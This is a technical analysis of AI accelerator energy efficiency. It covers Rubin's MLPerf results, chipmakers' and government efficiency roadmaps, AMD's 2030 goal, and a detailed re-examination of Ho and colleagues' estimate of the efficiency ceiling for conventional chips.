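The batch-size advantage largely disappears in training, which processes thousands of tokens at once and has no user waiting for the next one. Nvidia reports that in the November 2026 MLPerf training results, Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as the GB300 on seven models. The largest speedup was on DeepSeek-V3, where 1,024 Rubins reached the target accuracy in 4.14 minutes and the same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes.

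Nvidia compared speed per GPU rather than per watt. Dividing by rated power gives a rough conversion:

| | Speed per GPU | Per watt, Rubin at 2,300 W | Per watt, Rubin at 1,800 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest two of the seven | × 1.4 | × 0.85 | × 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | × 2 | × 1.2 | × 1.6 |

Both chips may have drawn less than their ratings, and networking and other equipment probably add proportionally less to Rubin's power than to the GB300's. Even so, a company that trains models with a fixed amount of power might gain little or nothing on some workloads by replacing GB300s with Rubins, at least with late-2026 software.

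## What chipmakers' roadmaps promise for the next ten years

Published targets for the coming years imply that computation per watt will grow by 4 to 65 per cent a year. The low figures are for transistors alone, and the high ones are for whole racks or for microelectronics as a whole. The roadmap of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and AMD, implies that new transistors would raise efficiency by 10 to 13 per cent a year. Improvements in chip design, number formats, packaging and data movement would have to add another 24 to 27 per cent a year to keep up the past trend of about 40 per cent.

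### Four sets of targets as yearly rates

IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, gives the most cautious figure. Its *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update More Moore* (2020) forecasts that the energy of one switching event will fall by about 11 per cent per manufacturing generation up to 2034. TSMC (2025) states that its A14 process, due in 2028, will use up to 30 per cent less power than its 2025 N2 process at the same speed. The chip designer AMD aims to make its racks 20 times as efficient in 2030 as in 2024, according to its *Advancing Data Center Sustainability*. The US Department of Energy wants a hundredfold gain in ten years and a thousandfold gain in twenty, according to Mamaluy and colleagues.

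| Source | Kind of statement | What it measures | Stated change | Efficiency growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Forecast | Energy per switching event | 11% less per generation, 2020–2034 | 4% |
| TSMC | Manufacturer's specification | Power at equal speed | 25–30% less, 2025–2028 | 10–13% |
| AMD | Company goal | Rack performance per watt | × 20, 2024–2030 | 65% |
| Department of Energy | Policy aim | Microelectronics efficiency | × 100 in ten years | 58% |
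| Department of Energy | Policy aim | Microelectronics efficiency | × 1,000 in twenty years | 41% |

The IEEE rate is based on a new generation every 2.8 years, because the forecast lists six generations from 2020 to 2034. The lower end of TSMC's range comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*, which gives the saving as 25 to 30 per cent.

TSMC's figures are probably the most dependable of the four, since its customers design chips around them years in advance. AMD controls its own products, but it also chose the measure it judges them by. The Department of Energy makes no chips, and its target is what it would like the industry to achieve. Its twenty-year figure is less ambitious than it looks, because a hundredfold gain in the first decade would leave only a tenfold gain, or 26 per cent a year, for the second. The average over both decades is almost exactly the past trend.

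AMD says its goal of a 20-fold improvement is almost three times what the industry would achieve over the same six years at its 2018 to 2025 pace. That implies an industry gain of a little under sevenfold, or about 37 per cent a year, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 40 per cent for leading chips.

### What new transistors can supply

Compared with TSMC's N2 process, a circuit made in its A14 process can use up to 30 per cent less power at the same speed or run up to 15 per cent faster at the same power. A designer who uses all of the improvement for speed therefore gets at most 15 per cent more computation per joule. The next table extends each rate over ten years, assuming that later generations bring the same gains. It also shows how much improvement would have to come from other sources for computation per joule to grow by 40 per cent a year, or a factor of 29 in a decade.

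| Gain from transistors | Per year | Over ten years | Needed from everything else, per year | Needed over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 30% less power | 13% | × 3.3 | 24% | × 9 |
| TSMC, 25% less power | 10% | × 2.6 | 27% | × 11 |
| TSMC, 15% more speed | 5% | × 1.6 | 34% | × 18 |
| IEEE, 11% less energy per switch | 4% | × 1.5 | 34% | × 19 |

AI chips are likely to fall between these rows. Nvidia, for example, seems to have used much of Rubin's power saving to raise its clock speed. TSMC's figures cover only logic circuits. If memory and external links used 30 per cent of a chip's power and did not improve, a 30 per cent saving in the logic would cut the total by 21 per cent, equivalent to an improvement of 8 per cent a year.

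Refinements within a generation bring smaller gains. TSMC (2026) plans N2U, a version of its 2-nanometre technology, for 2028. It is meant to use 8 to 10 per cent less power than N2P, the version that was due in late 2026, which is a reduction of 4 to 5 per cent a year. A13, due in 2029, is meant to reduce the area of A14 designs by 6 per cent. TSMC says it will also improve power efficiency but gives no figure.

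IEEE's forecast is lower partly because it tracks the energy of a switching event, while TSMC compares whole circuits at equal speed. IEEE also expected capacitance and voltage to fall more slowly. A new transistor is usually faster at a given voltage, so the designer can lower the voltage until the circuit runs only as fast as the old one. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 V, for example, reduces C × V² by 27 per cent, nearly as much as TSMC promises from the entire move to a new process.

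The IEEE forecast is also old, since IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* lists newer editions up to a 2025 update. Ho and colleagues criticise the series for unclear methods and a lack of uncertainty ranges. Still, in 2020 IEEE aimed to cut the energy per switch by over 30 per cent every two to three years, which would raise efficiency by 13 to 20 per cent a year. It expected the industry to achieve about a third of that reduction per generation and called the shortfall a critical challenge.

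Newer evidence agrees with one part of the IEEE forecast, that transistor dimensions would level off around 2028. The Belgian research centre imec now expects the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, to stay at 42 nanometres from the A10 generation through A5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. (Names such as A10, for 10 ångströms or 1 nanometre, no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip.) Density would still increase because manufacturers would stack transistors and move wiring, but a stacked transistor of the same size does not automatically need less energy to switch.

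### Gate-all-around transistors and power from the back

N2 is TSMC's first process with gate-all-around transistors. In the older FinFET design, current flows through a thin upright fin of silicon, and the gate covers three sides of it. In the new design, current flows through a stack of flat silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds each one, so less current leaks through when the transistor is off. Designers can therefore lower the threshold voltage, and with it the supply voltage, without the usual increase in leakage.

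The benefit should be largest at low voltage. Lammers, in Semiconductor Digest, quotes Geoffrey Yeap of TSMC as saying that N2's performance per watt is "substantially better" below 0.6 V, with 20 per cent more speed. This matters more than peak speed to an operator short of electricity, because running chips slowly and efficiently then requires less extra silicon.

Power delivery from the back of the chip addresses a different loss, the one in the wires that supply current. In a conventional chip, current reaches the transistors from above, through the same layers of fine wiring that carry signals. The resistance of these wires rises steeply as they get thinner, partly because electrons scatter more at the surfaces and the lining that keeps copper from spreading into the chip takes up more of their width. The currents have also become very large. Delivering all of Rubin's 2,300 W at 0.7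 V would take about 3,300 amperes. A resistance of just ten millionths of an ohm in the supply path would then waste 108 W and lower the voltage at the transistors by 33 millivolts.

With backside delivery, the manufacturer thins the silicon and brings power in from below through short, thick conductors. These lose less voltage, so the chip can run from a lower supply voltage. The signal wires above also have more room and can take shorter routes. TSMC's version, Super Power Rail, was due first in the A16 process in the second half of 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2025*. A version of A14 with the same feature, now called A12, should follow in 2029. A chipmaker gets the main benefit of backside delivery only once, when it adopts it.

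TSMC is also working on a voltage regulator for AI chips that sits inside the chip package and delivers five times as much power per unit of area as a separate regulator on the circuit board. Power can then cross the board at a higher voltage. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power, which cuts the energy lost to resistance in the board to a quarter.

### Stacked chips, memory and optical links

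Moving a bit usually takes much more energy than storing it. Ho and colleagues estimate that storing a bit in main memory takes about 10 femtojoules, while accessing it takes about 5,000. Nearly all of the access energy goes into finding the bit and charging the wires that carry it, so bringing memory closer to the processor could save far more energy than improving the memory cell.

Stacking chips shortens the wires between them most. A centimetre of charged wire stores about 500 femtojoules, while a 50-micrometre vertical connection with the same capacitance per unit length would store 2.5 femtojoules. Real connections need contact pads and driver circuits that add to this energy, but the potential saving is large. TSMC plans to offer stacks of two A14 chips from 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit area as its stacks of N2 chips.

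Heat limits what designers can put in a 3D chip stack. IEEE forecast that 3D integration would make power density a serious problem after 2031. In 2034, a chip held at constant power density would average 0.8 gigahertz, although its transistors could run at 2.9 gigahertz. Slower clocks need not reduce efficiency, but an owner would have to buy more chips to do the same work.

For accelerators, the next gains in memory are likely to come from larger packages and better HBM. TSMC makes packages with 5.5 times the area that its equipment can print at once. In 2028 it plans to reach 14 times that printable area, with about ten large computing chips and 20 stacks of HBM in a package. More data can then move within the package, where a link probably uses less energy than the 1 to 10 picojoules per bit of ordinary off-chip links. These dates can slip, as in 2026, when TSMC gave 2029 as the date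 for an even larger, wafer-sized system that it had scheduled for 2027 a year earlier.

Rubin's specifications give a rough upper limit on the gain from better memory. If the chip moved data at its full 19.2 terabytes a second and used 5.5 picojoules per bit, as HBM2 does, memory traffic would use about 845 W, or 37 per cent of the chip's maximum power. Halving the energy per bit would save 18 per cent of the chip's power and let the same amount of power do 1.2 times as much work. Rubin's newer memory should already use less energy per bit than HBM2, which leaves less to gain, and work that rarely uses the full bandwidth would benefit less.

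Optical links save energy over longer distances. Most data centres convert electrical signals to light in pluggable modules at the edge of the circuit board. The signals first cross the board in copper, which weakens and distorts them, so the chips need strong drivers and circuits that restore the signal. Co-packaged optics places the converter beside the chip and avoids most of that path. TSMC planned to start production in 2026 and says its version is twice as power-efficient as a pluggable module, with a tenth of the delay.

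Halving the power used for optical conversion would directly save only a modest amount across a whole site. In Epoch AI's breakdown, switches and management computers use about 88 kilowatts of each megawatt. Optical conversion uses only part of that, so halving its power would free less than 44 kilowatts and allow less than about 5 per cent more computing. Links inside servers could add to the saving. The greater benefit may come indirectly from faster connections, which raise utilisation by reducing the time accelerators spend waiting.

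### AMD's goal for 2030

AMD set its twentyfold goal in June 2025, as StorageReview's *AMD AI Energy Efficiency Up 4x Since 2024* reports, and published its first full comparison with the plan in August 2026:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator in the rack | MI300X | MI355X | MI455X | – | – | – | – |
| Planned efficiency | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 20 |
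| Achieved, by AMD's estimate | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.0 | – | – | – | – |

AMD was slightly behind schedule in 2025 and ahead of it in 2026. The 2026 figure is partly modelled because AMD lacked complete measurements of the MI455X, but the company expects the final result to be within 5 per cent of it. Going from 4 to 20 now requires growth of 50 per cent a year for four years.

The score is not simply FLOP per joule. AMD combines improvements in arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth of the links between accelerators, and divides the result by the rack's power. The weights are:

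| | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Links between accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Inference, original method | 45% | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| Inference, since 2026 | 35% | 50% | 15% |

AMD's score gives training and inference equal weight. If AMD adds up the weighted improvements, a rack whose only change was links five times as fast would score 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 in training, with no increase in peak arithmetic speed. Faster links help real workloads, so the score may measure useful work better than a peak rating does. But AMD also presents the goal as 20 times more FLOPs per watt, which does not follow from the score. Giving memory more weight in inference is reasonable for text generation, but it also means AMD changed the measure after setting the target.

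Lower precision also counts towards the goal. AMD assumes that 16-bit arithmetic made up 93 per cent of training operations in 2024 and makes up 65 per cent in 2026. Its share of inference operations falls from 66 to 15 per cent over the same period, while the share of 4-bit arithmetic rises from zero to 40 per cent. If each halving of the number of bits doubles the speed, this shift would make the same chip 1.2 times as fast in training and 1.75 times as fast in inference.

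By 2030, moving entirely to four bits would multiply the arithmetic part of the score by 3.3 to 3.9. Transistors, design, memory and links would have to supply the remaining factor of 5 to 6, or 32 to 35 per cent a year. Over the past decade, Nvidia's chips gained 20 to 23 per cent a year from sources other than precision and the first matrix units. AMD's goal therefore looks difficult if one counts only arithmetic, and easier if bandwidth per watt rises quickly.

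An earlier version of AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability* added a fivefold gain from software and algorithms to the twentyfold goal, for a total gain of 100 times by 2030. The fivefold gain is in how much capability a model gets from its operations, so it should not count toward operations per joule. Part of it was also credited to lower precision, which the twentyfold goal already includes.

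AMD illustrates the goal with a training run of 9.87 × 10²⁴ operations that lasts two weeks. It would take about 570 racks and 9 gigawatt-hours with 2024 equipment, and about two racks and 450 megawatt-hours with that of 2030. From these figures:

| | 2024 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per rack (kW) | 47 | 670 |
| Operations per joule (10¹²) | 0.30 | 6.1 |

The roughly 300-fold drop in the number of racks comes mostly from each rack drawing 14 times as much power. At a site with a fixed power supply, only the 20-fold gain in efficiency increases the amount of computation. The 2024 figure is about a fifth of the H100's peak rating because AMD uses delivered speed and the power of the whole rack, including its fans and pumps. AMD leaves out cooling outside the rack, so efficiency for the whole facility would be lower in both years.

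### How AMD's goal for 2025 turned out

AMD has a record of meeting such goals. In 2014 it promised to make its mobile processors 25 times as efficient in typical use by 2020, and AMD reported 31.7 times. The next goal was a thirtyfold gain for AI training and scientific computing between 2020 and 2025, or 97 per cent a year. AMD reported this progress:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
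|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 30 |
| Achieved | 1.0 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 13.5 | 28.3 | 37.9 |

For each generation, AMD measured how fast a machine with one processor and four accelerators multiplied matrices of about 4,000 by 4,000 numbers. It divided that speed by the machine's rated power and adjusted for idle time and cooling. It then averaged the results for AI training and scientific computing, weighting each by the electricity AMD expected it to use in 2025, which gave training 87 per cent of the weight.

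The test needed no network between machines and spent little time waiting for memory, so real training runs probably gained less. Much of the gain came in the first year, when efficiency rose 3.9-fold as AMD moved from the MI50 to the MI100, its first accelerator with matrix units. Nvidia had already added matrix units with the V100. From 2021 to 2025, efficiency rose 9.7-fold, or 76 per cent a year.

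Both of AMD's goals cover the move from the MI300X to the MI355X. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.34 under the old method and 1.7 under the new one. The hardware is the same apart from the surrounding rack, so much of the difference must come from what AMD counts. A forecast that used AMD's 65 per cent a year as growth in FLOP per joule would probably be too high for this reason alone.

### The Department of Energy's hundredfold target

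Mamaluy and colleagues describe the department's target as covering "microelectronics energy efficiency", without specifying a chip or workload as the starting point. The energy per operation that the target implies depends heavily on that starting point. If it is the 10 to 100 picojoules per operation that they give for whole systems, a hundredfold gain would bring the energy down to between 0.1 and 1 picojoule, and a thousandfold gain to between 0.01 and 0.1.

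Mamaluy and colleagues argue that better transistors alone cannot achieve this. A digital multiply-add involves thousands of switching events and the wiring between them, and they estimate that its logic uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules, excluding data movement. They expect the solution to come from circuits that replace most of those events with a few transfers of charge. But their lowest figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, and a 4-bit multiplier needs only about a fifth as many transistors.

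Measured by peak ratings, the industry has already reached part of the target. Rubin's 4-bit rating at full power works out to 0.066 picojoules per operation, less than a thousandth of the upper end of the system-level range. A hundredfold gain from that rating would mean 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, about a third of the limit that Ho and colleagues calculate for conventional chips. A thousandfold gain would be about three times that limit.

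## The 2023 estimate of how efficient conventional chips can become

In 2023 Ho and colleagues calculated that conventional chips could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit FLOP per joule, roughly 300 times Rubin's rating at full power. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, and it assumes transistors that switch with a handful of electrons instead of the few hundred they use now. Other researchers put the limit near 100 femtojoules per operation, or 10¹³ operations per joule, but Rubin's four-bit rating already exceeds that.

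### The model and its ranges

The model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = energy per switch × switches + capacitance per metre × length × wires × voltage²

The wire term uses the full C × V², the energy lost in one cycle of charging and draining. Ho and colleagues assumed a temperature of 300 K and chose four-bit operations to get an optimistic limit.

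The input values for an ideal future chip are unknown, so each input gets a range. The midpoints below are geometric means (the square root of the product of the low and high ends), which suit ranges that span a factor of ten or more.

| Quantity | Range | Midpoint | Basis for the optimistic end | Basis for the pessimistic end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (aJ) | 0.03–1 | 0.17 | Lowest theoretical estimate | Somewhat above the highest estimate, 0.6 |
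| Switches per FLOP | 30–3,000 | 300 | Bare multiplier, a tenth of it switching | Tenfold overhead, all of it switching |
| Wire capacitance (pF/cm) | 0.2–2 | 0.63 | Tenfold improvement | Today's value |
| Length per wire (nm) | 12.5–190 | 49 | Transistors 2.5 nm wide | IEEE's forecast of gate pitch for 2037 |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30–3,000 | 300 | One per switch | One per switch |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1–0.6 | 0.24 | Judgement, between theory and circuit studies | IEEE forecast |

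Ho and colleagues base their range for the energy per switch on Landauer's bound, k_B T ln 2. A transistor that held its state with so little energy would constantly lose it to thermal noise, so they add one to two orders of magnitude for reliability. *Energy efficiency limits of logic and memory* by Agarwal, Cook and colleagues, one of the works behind this range, predicts that shrinking logic will eventually make it unreliable. Chips can correct or tolerate the errors, but this takes more work as the energy per switch falls.

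The estimate of the number of switches starts from the 368-transistor multiplier described earlier. Designing the circuit as a whole might reduce it to 300 transistors, and the low estimate of 30 switches assumes that a tenth of them switch. The high estimate of 3,000 assumes that all 300 switch and that control logic multiplies the total by ten. The tenfold overhead is based on the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, 1.83 billion clock ticks a second and 989.4 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, or 148,000 transistors for each operation completed per tick. If a third of those transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times the 4,800 that Ho and colleagues estimate for a 16-bit multiplier.

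Wire capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps since 2007. Better insulation between the wires could reduce it by at most a factor of about four. Thinner wires or wider spacing would also reduce it, but thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signals, and wider spacing makes the chip larger. The tenfold improvement at the optimistic end of the estimate is therefore generous.

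Ho and colleagues infer the average length of wire each transistor charges from the H100's power. At 700 W, the chip uses 0.38 microjoules per clock cycle. If 8 billion transistors switch in each cycle, and each charges a wire of 2 picofarads per centimetre to 1 V, the wires must average 240 nanometres. That is five times the gate pitch of a 3-nanometre process, and the model applies the same ratio to future transistors. The smallest of these has a gate as narrow as one repeating unit of the silicon crystal. The inference is crude because it attributes all the chip's power to wires and uses 1 V instead of 0.7 V, but these simplifications roughly cancel out.

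Estimates of the lowest usable voltage differ widely. In theory, an ideal transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, but it then carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Bo Zhai and colleagues found that circuits such as a 16-bit multiplier use the least energy at around 0.2 V. Another estimate, cited by Ho and colleagues, is that transistors need at least 0.5 V in practice, with 0.2 V to keep leakage low and 0.3 V to deliver enough current. Ho and colleagues set their limit at 0.1 V to allow for Zhai's results while excluding 36 millivolts.

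### Why the model leaves out leakage

Ho and colleagues first considered a leakage of 10 nanoamperes per transistor, which would waste 520 W in an H100. But FinFETs can leak as little as about 0.2 picoamperes each, and 80 billion of them would then waste 0.01 W. With the lowest leakage that Ho and colleagues found in the literature and a supply of 0.1 V, the waste falls to between 4 and 24 millionths of a watt.

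The paper compares leakage with the power used for switching and wires, which is a hundredth of a watt for a chip that does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule. Leakage would be hundreds to thousands of times smaller. It becomes comparable only at the most optimistic end of the model, near 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

The model also omits the small energy needed to store a bit and the brief short circuit inside a gate while it switches. Ho and colleagues expect the short circuit to add at most a factor of 1.5.

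### A calculation with the midpoints

The midpoint values give these energies for one four-bit operation:

switching: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J × 300 = 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

wires: 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ m × 300 × (0.245 V)² = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

total: 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ J, or 9.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule

Transistors and wires contribute almost equally, so eliminating either one would only about double the result.

Ho and colleagues estimated the spread by drawing many random sets of values from the ranges, with each factor of ten within a range equally likely. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, about half the figure above. It is lower because the model adds two uncertain energies, and the larger one makes up most of the sum.

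A simpler case shows the effect. Suppose switching and wires each use either ten times more or ten times less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, with equal probability:

| Switching | Wires | Total energy (J) | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 × 10¹⁵ |
| High | Low | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Low | High | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Low | Low | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 × 10¹⁷ |

The midpoints give 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule, but the geometric mean of the four cases is lower, about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, because efficiency is high only if both energies are low. Ho and colleagues also let some parameters vary together, because voltage and wire dimensions may depend on each other in ways they could not specify. This widens the range for wires and increases the gap between the two figures.

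The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. If they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds lie between 0.9 × 10¹⁵ and 24 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule.

(The paper's table of results contains a slip. It gives the limit from wires alone as 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, which follows from multiplying by the voltage once instead of squaring it. The correct range is 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The simulation evidently used the square, because without it the mean could not exceed 3.6 × 10¹⁵.)

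### From the ceiling to 207 times the H100

The H100 has no four-bit arithmetic, so Ho and colleagues convert the ceiling to 16 bits. They assume that energy, like the size of a simple multiplier, grows with the square of the number of bits, so each operation takes 4² = 16 times as much:

4.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 16 = 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 16 bits

2.9 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 1.4 × 10¹² ≈ 207

Ho and colleagues interpret this as a 50 per cent chance that efficiency stops improving before it has risen about 207-fold. Their summary for Epoch AI gives the remaining improvement as 50 to 1,000 times. This range is roughly one standard deviation either way, so values outside it are quite possible under their model. According to the same summary, a year of the world's primary energy consumption would supply about 10³⁵ FLOP at the 16-bit ceiling, ten billion times as many as training GPT-4 took.

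The factor of 16 is the least certain step. It suits the multiplier, but a chip also has to move the numbers, and the energy needed to move them grows only in proportion to their length. If all the chip's energy use grew in proportion to length, the 16-bit ceiling would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, or 830 times the H100's efficiency.

### How much headroom Blackwell and Rubin leave

The next table shows the ceiling at each precision divided by the chips' dense ratings at full power. The 8-bit ceiling follows from the same square rule.

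| | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (FLOP per joule) | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Headroom above the H100 | × 207 | × 415 | – |
| Headroom above the GB200 | × 141 | × 282 | × 564 |
| Headroom above the B300 | × 164 | × 329 | × 439 |
| Headroom above Rubin | × 169 | × 154 | × 309 |

Rubin at four bits does 11 times as many operations per joule as the H100 at 16 bits, yet it has more headroom left, because the ceiling rises 16-fold between 16 and 4 bits while Rubin's rating rises only 8.75-fold. The GB200's rating rises only fourfold, so its headroom doubles with every halving of the bits. The four-bit ceiling is about 3,300 times the H100's 16-bit rating, compared with 11 times for Rubin's four-bit rating.

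At Rubin's lower power setting, the four-bit headroom is a factor of 240 to 290. The uncertainty in the ceiling matters much more than the power setting. Within one standard deviation of the estimated ceiling, the headroom over Rubin at full power is a factor of about 60 to 1,500.

How much of this an owner could use depends on the workload. The headroom at four bits includes the full saving from smaller multipliers, which Blackwell's designers did not obtain. For work that must stay at 16 bits, Rubin's headroom is 169, slightly more than either Blackwell chip's, so all of the reduction in 16-bit headroom since the H100 came with Blackwell.

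### Testing the number of switches

Actual four-bit chips now allow a check that was not possible in 2023. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, runs at 2.38 gigahertz and is rated at 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so it has about 22,800 transistors for each operation it completes per clock cycle. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, an operation takes about 2,300 switches. The same calculation for the GB200 gives about 4,000, a figure outside the model's range.

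Rubin probably uses fewer than 2,300 switches per operation. At the 31 attojoules per gate calculated earlier from Mamaluy and colleagues' simulation, that many would take about 2,500 W for the gates alone, more than the chip's maximum power. If the gates use half of its power and wires the rest, each operation takes about 1,100 switches. A chip would then need a quarter to a third as many switches per operation as Rubin to reach the midpoint of 300, which seems achievable with larger matrix units and fewer general-purpose circuits.

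The model's figure of thirty switches per operation is much harder to defend, because it covers only multiplication, whereas a matrix unit also has to add each product to a running total. A simple 32-bit adder has 32 full adders of 28 transistors each, or about 900 transistors, three times as many as the multiplier. A multiplication and an addition together need about 1,200 transistors. Chip ratings count them as two operations, so each needs about 600 transistors, or 60 switches if a tenth of the transistors switch. Floating-point addition needs even more circuitry, and none of these counts include control logic.

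### Testing the energy per switch and the voltage

Most of the possible improvement comes from using less energy per switch. The midpoint example is about 600 times as efficient as Rubin. Using fewer switches accounts for a factor of 3.5, and the remaining factor of nearly 180 comes from cutting the energy per switch from 31 to 0.17 attojoules. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.245 V would reduce that energy 8-fold. The gate's capacitance would also have to fall 22-fold, from 64 to about 3 attofarads.

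A gate of 64 attofarads at 0.7 V holds about 280 electrons, while the gate in the midpoint example holds only about four. Some combinations of energy and voltage within the model's ranges are impossible for ordinary gates, since 0.03 attojoules at 0.6 V corresponds to a third of an electron.

Mamaluy and colleagues set a stricter limit for logic that must not make errors, at about 100 k_B T, or 0.4 attojoules, per switching event. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the model's range for the energy per switch lies below that limit. They add that neural networks tolerate some errors and could operate below the limit, though an error in an exponent or in a chip's control circuits would do far more damage than one in a small weight.

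The model leaves out leakage, which becomes significant at very low voltage. Even in an ideal transistor at room temperature, reducing the gate voltage by 60 millivolts cuts the current at most tenfold. With a 0.1 V supply, the on current can therefore be at most about 46 times the off current. Suppose a tenth of the transistors switch during each clock tick, and a tick lasts 20 times as long as one switch. For every transistor that switches, ten leak for 20 times as long, so leakage uses more than four times as much energy as switching (200 ÷ 46). At 0.2 V, the on current can be about 2,150 times the off current, and leakage adds only 9 per cent to the switching energy. This rough calculation agrees with Zhai's optimum of around 0.2 V. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is negligible only if the voltage stays high enough.

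The Intel test processor described earlier was most efficient at a higher voltage, 0.45 V in Borkar's figures. Newer transistors leak less, so their most efficient voltage should be lower, but they would still run slowly at that voltage. The Intel chip ran about 300 times slower at 0.28 V than at 1.2 V, and an owner would have to buy correspondingly more chips to do the same work in the same time.

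The cost of those extra chips may matter before physics does. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. At those prices, a buyer would not accept a chip running at half speed even if its electricity were free. A fixed power supply makes efficiency more valuable, but hardly enough to justify buying hundreds of times as many chips.

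Each row of the table shows the midpoint calculation with one assumption changed, except the last row, which also includes the change from the row before it. A simulation with the same changes would usually give a lower mean.

| Assumption | FLOP per joule | Headroom above Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| All midpoints | 9.3 × 10¹⁵ | × 610 |
| Voltage range from 0.2 V | 6.1 × 10¹⁵ | × 400 |
| At least 0.4 aJ per switch | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | × 270 |
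| Voltage range from 0.5 V | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | × 200 |
| 3,000 switches and wires | 0.9 × 10¹⁵ | × 61 |
| Wires at the pessimistic end, including 0.6 V | 0.24 × 10¹⁵ | × 16 |
| The same, with today's gate capacitance | 0.09 × 10¹⁵ | × 6 |

Raising the lowest voltage changes little, because the model does not tie the energy per switch to the voltage. The last two rows use IEEE's forecast values for wires, gate pitch and voltage in the 2030s. The remaining gain with those values is 6- to 16-fold, and most of the 300-fold headroom depends on transistors and wires that no industry roadmap includes.

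### Wires outside the arithmetic unit and energy recovery

Ho and colleagues model only the wires inside an arithmetic unit, which are at most 190 nanometres long. This leaves out the wires that carry numbers to the unit from memory. At the midpoint capacitance and voltage, sending one bit across a centimetre of chip takes about 38 femtojoules, about 350 times the model's total for an operation.

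A four-bit number and its share of a scale factor occupy 4.5 bits, so moving them one centimetre takes 170 femtojoules. A matrix unit would have to use the number about 1,600 times before the arithmetic took as much energy as the movement. If the number came from HBM, at the 5.5 picojoules per bit given earlier for HBM2, the unit would have to use it over 200,000 times. Better memory would reduce the number of uses needed, but the ceiling applies to large matrix multiplications in which each number stays near the multipliers. Generating text for a few users reuses each weight far too few times to approach that ceiling.

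The model also assumes that a chip turns all the energy of each switch into heat, so circuits that recover some of that energy could exceed the ceiling. The ceiling applies only to conventional chips, which Ho and colleagues define as chips that compute digitally with electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and use no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. Several technologies outside this definition could also exceed the ceiling.

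### The supposed floor of 100 femtojoules

Katti and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They write that the best systems are approaching a "CMOS energy floor" of about 100 femtojoules per operation, after which progress will need new devices and materials. They do not specify what they mean by an operation, which matters because a multiply-add counts as two FLOP and a 16-bit multiplier has over 20 times as many transistors as a 4-bit one.

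They credit the figure to two works, including Ho and colleagues' paper, but that paper contains no such floor. Its mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule equals 0.21 femtojoules per four-bit operation, about 470 times lower than the figure credited to it. Even its efficiency ceiling for 16-bit operations corresponds to only 3.4 femtojoules per operation. The paper also gives about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, but this is an estimate for existing hardware, not a limit.

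The other work, *Efficient reservoir computing with memristors* (Marinella and Agarwal, 2019), is a short commentary on a type of neural network built from devices whose resistance stores data. Later slides from Sandia National Laboratories include a chart adapted from it. The chart plots the energy of a "useful computation" from ENIAC to Google's TPU and labels the lower limit "Digital CMOS Limits?". Such a chart has to combine very different operations, from the additions of a 1940s computer to the 8-bit arithmetic of an AI chip, so it can show a long-term trend but can't locate a limit to within a factor of ten.

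Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2019) give some of the evidence for the pessimism. Apple's A12 phone processor did 5 trillion 8-bit operations a second on roughly 2.5 to 5 W, or 0.5 to 1 picojoule per operation, and the slides raise the question of whether this is "nearing digital limits". In *Reliability Implications of Energy-Efficient Analog Processing*, Marinella describes efficiency as starting to saturate at 1 to 5 trillion operations per second per watt, or 0.2 to 1 picojoule per operation.

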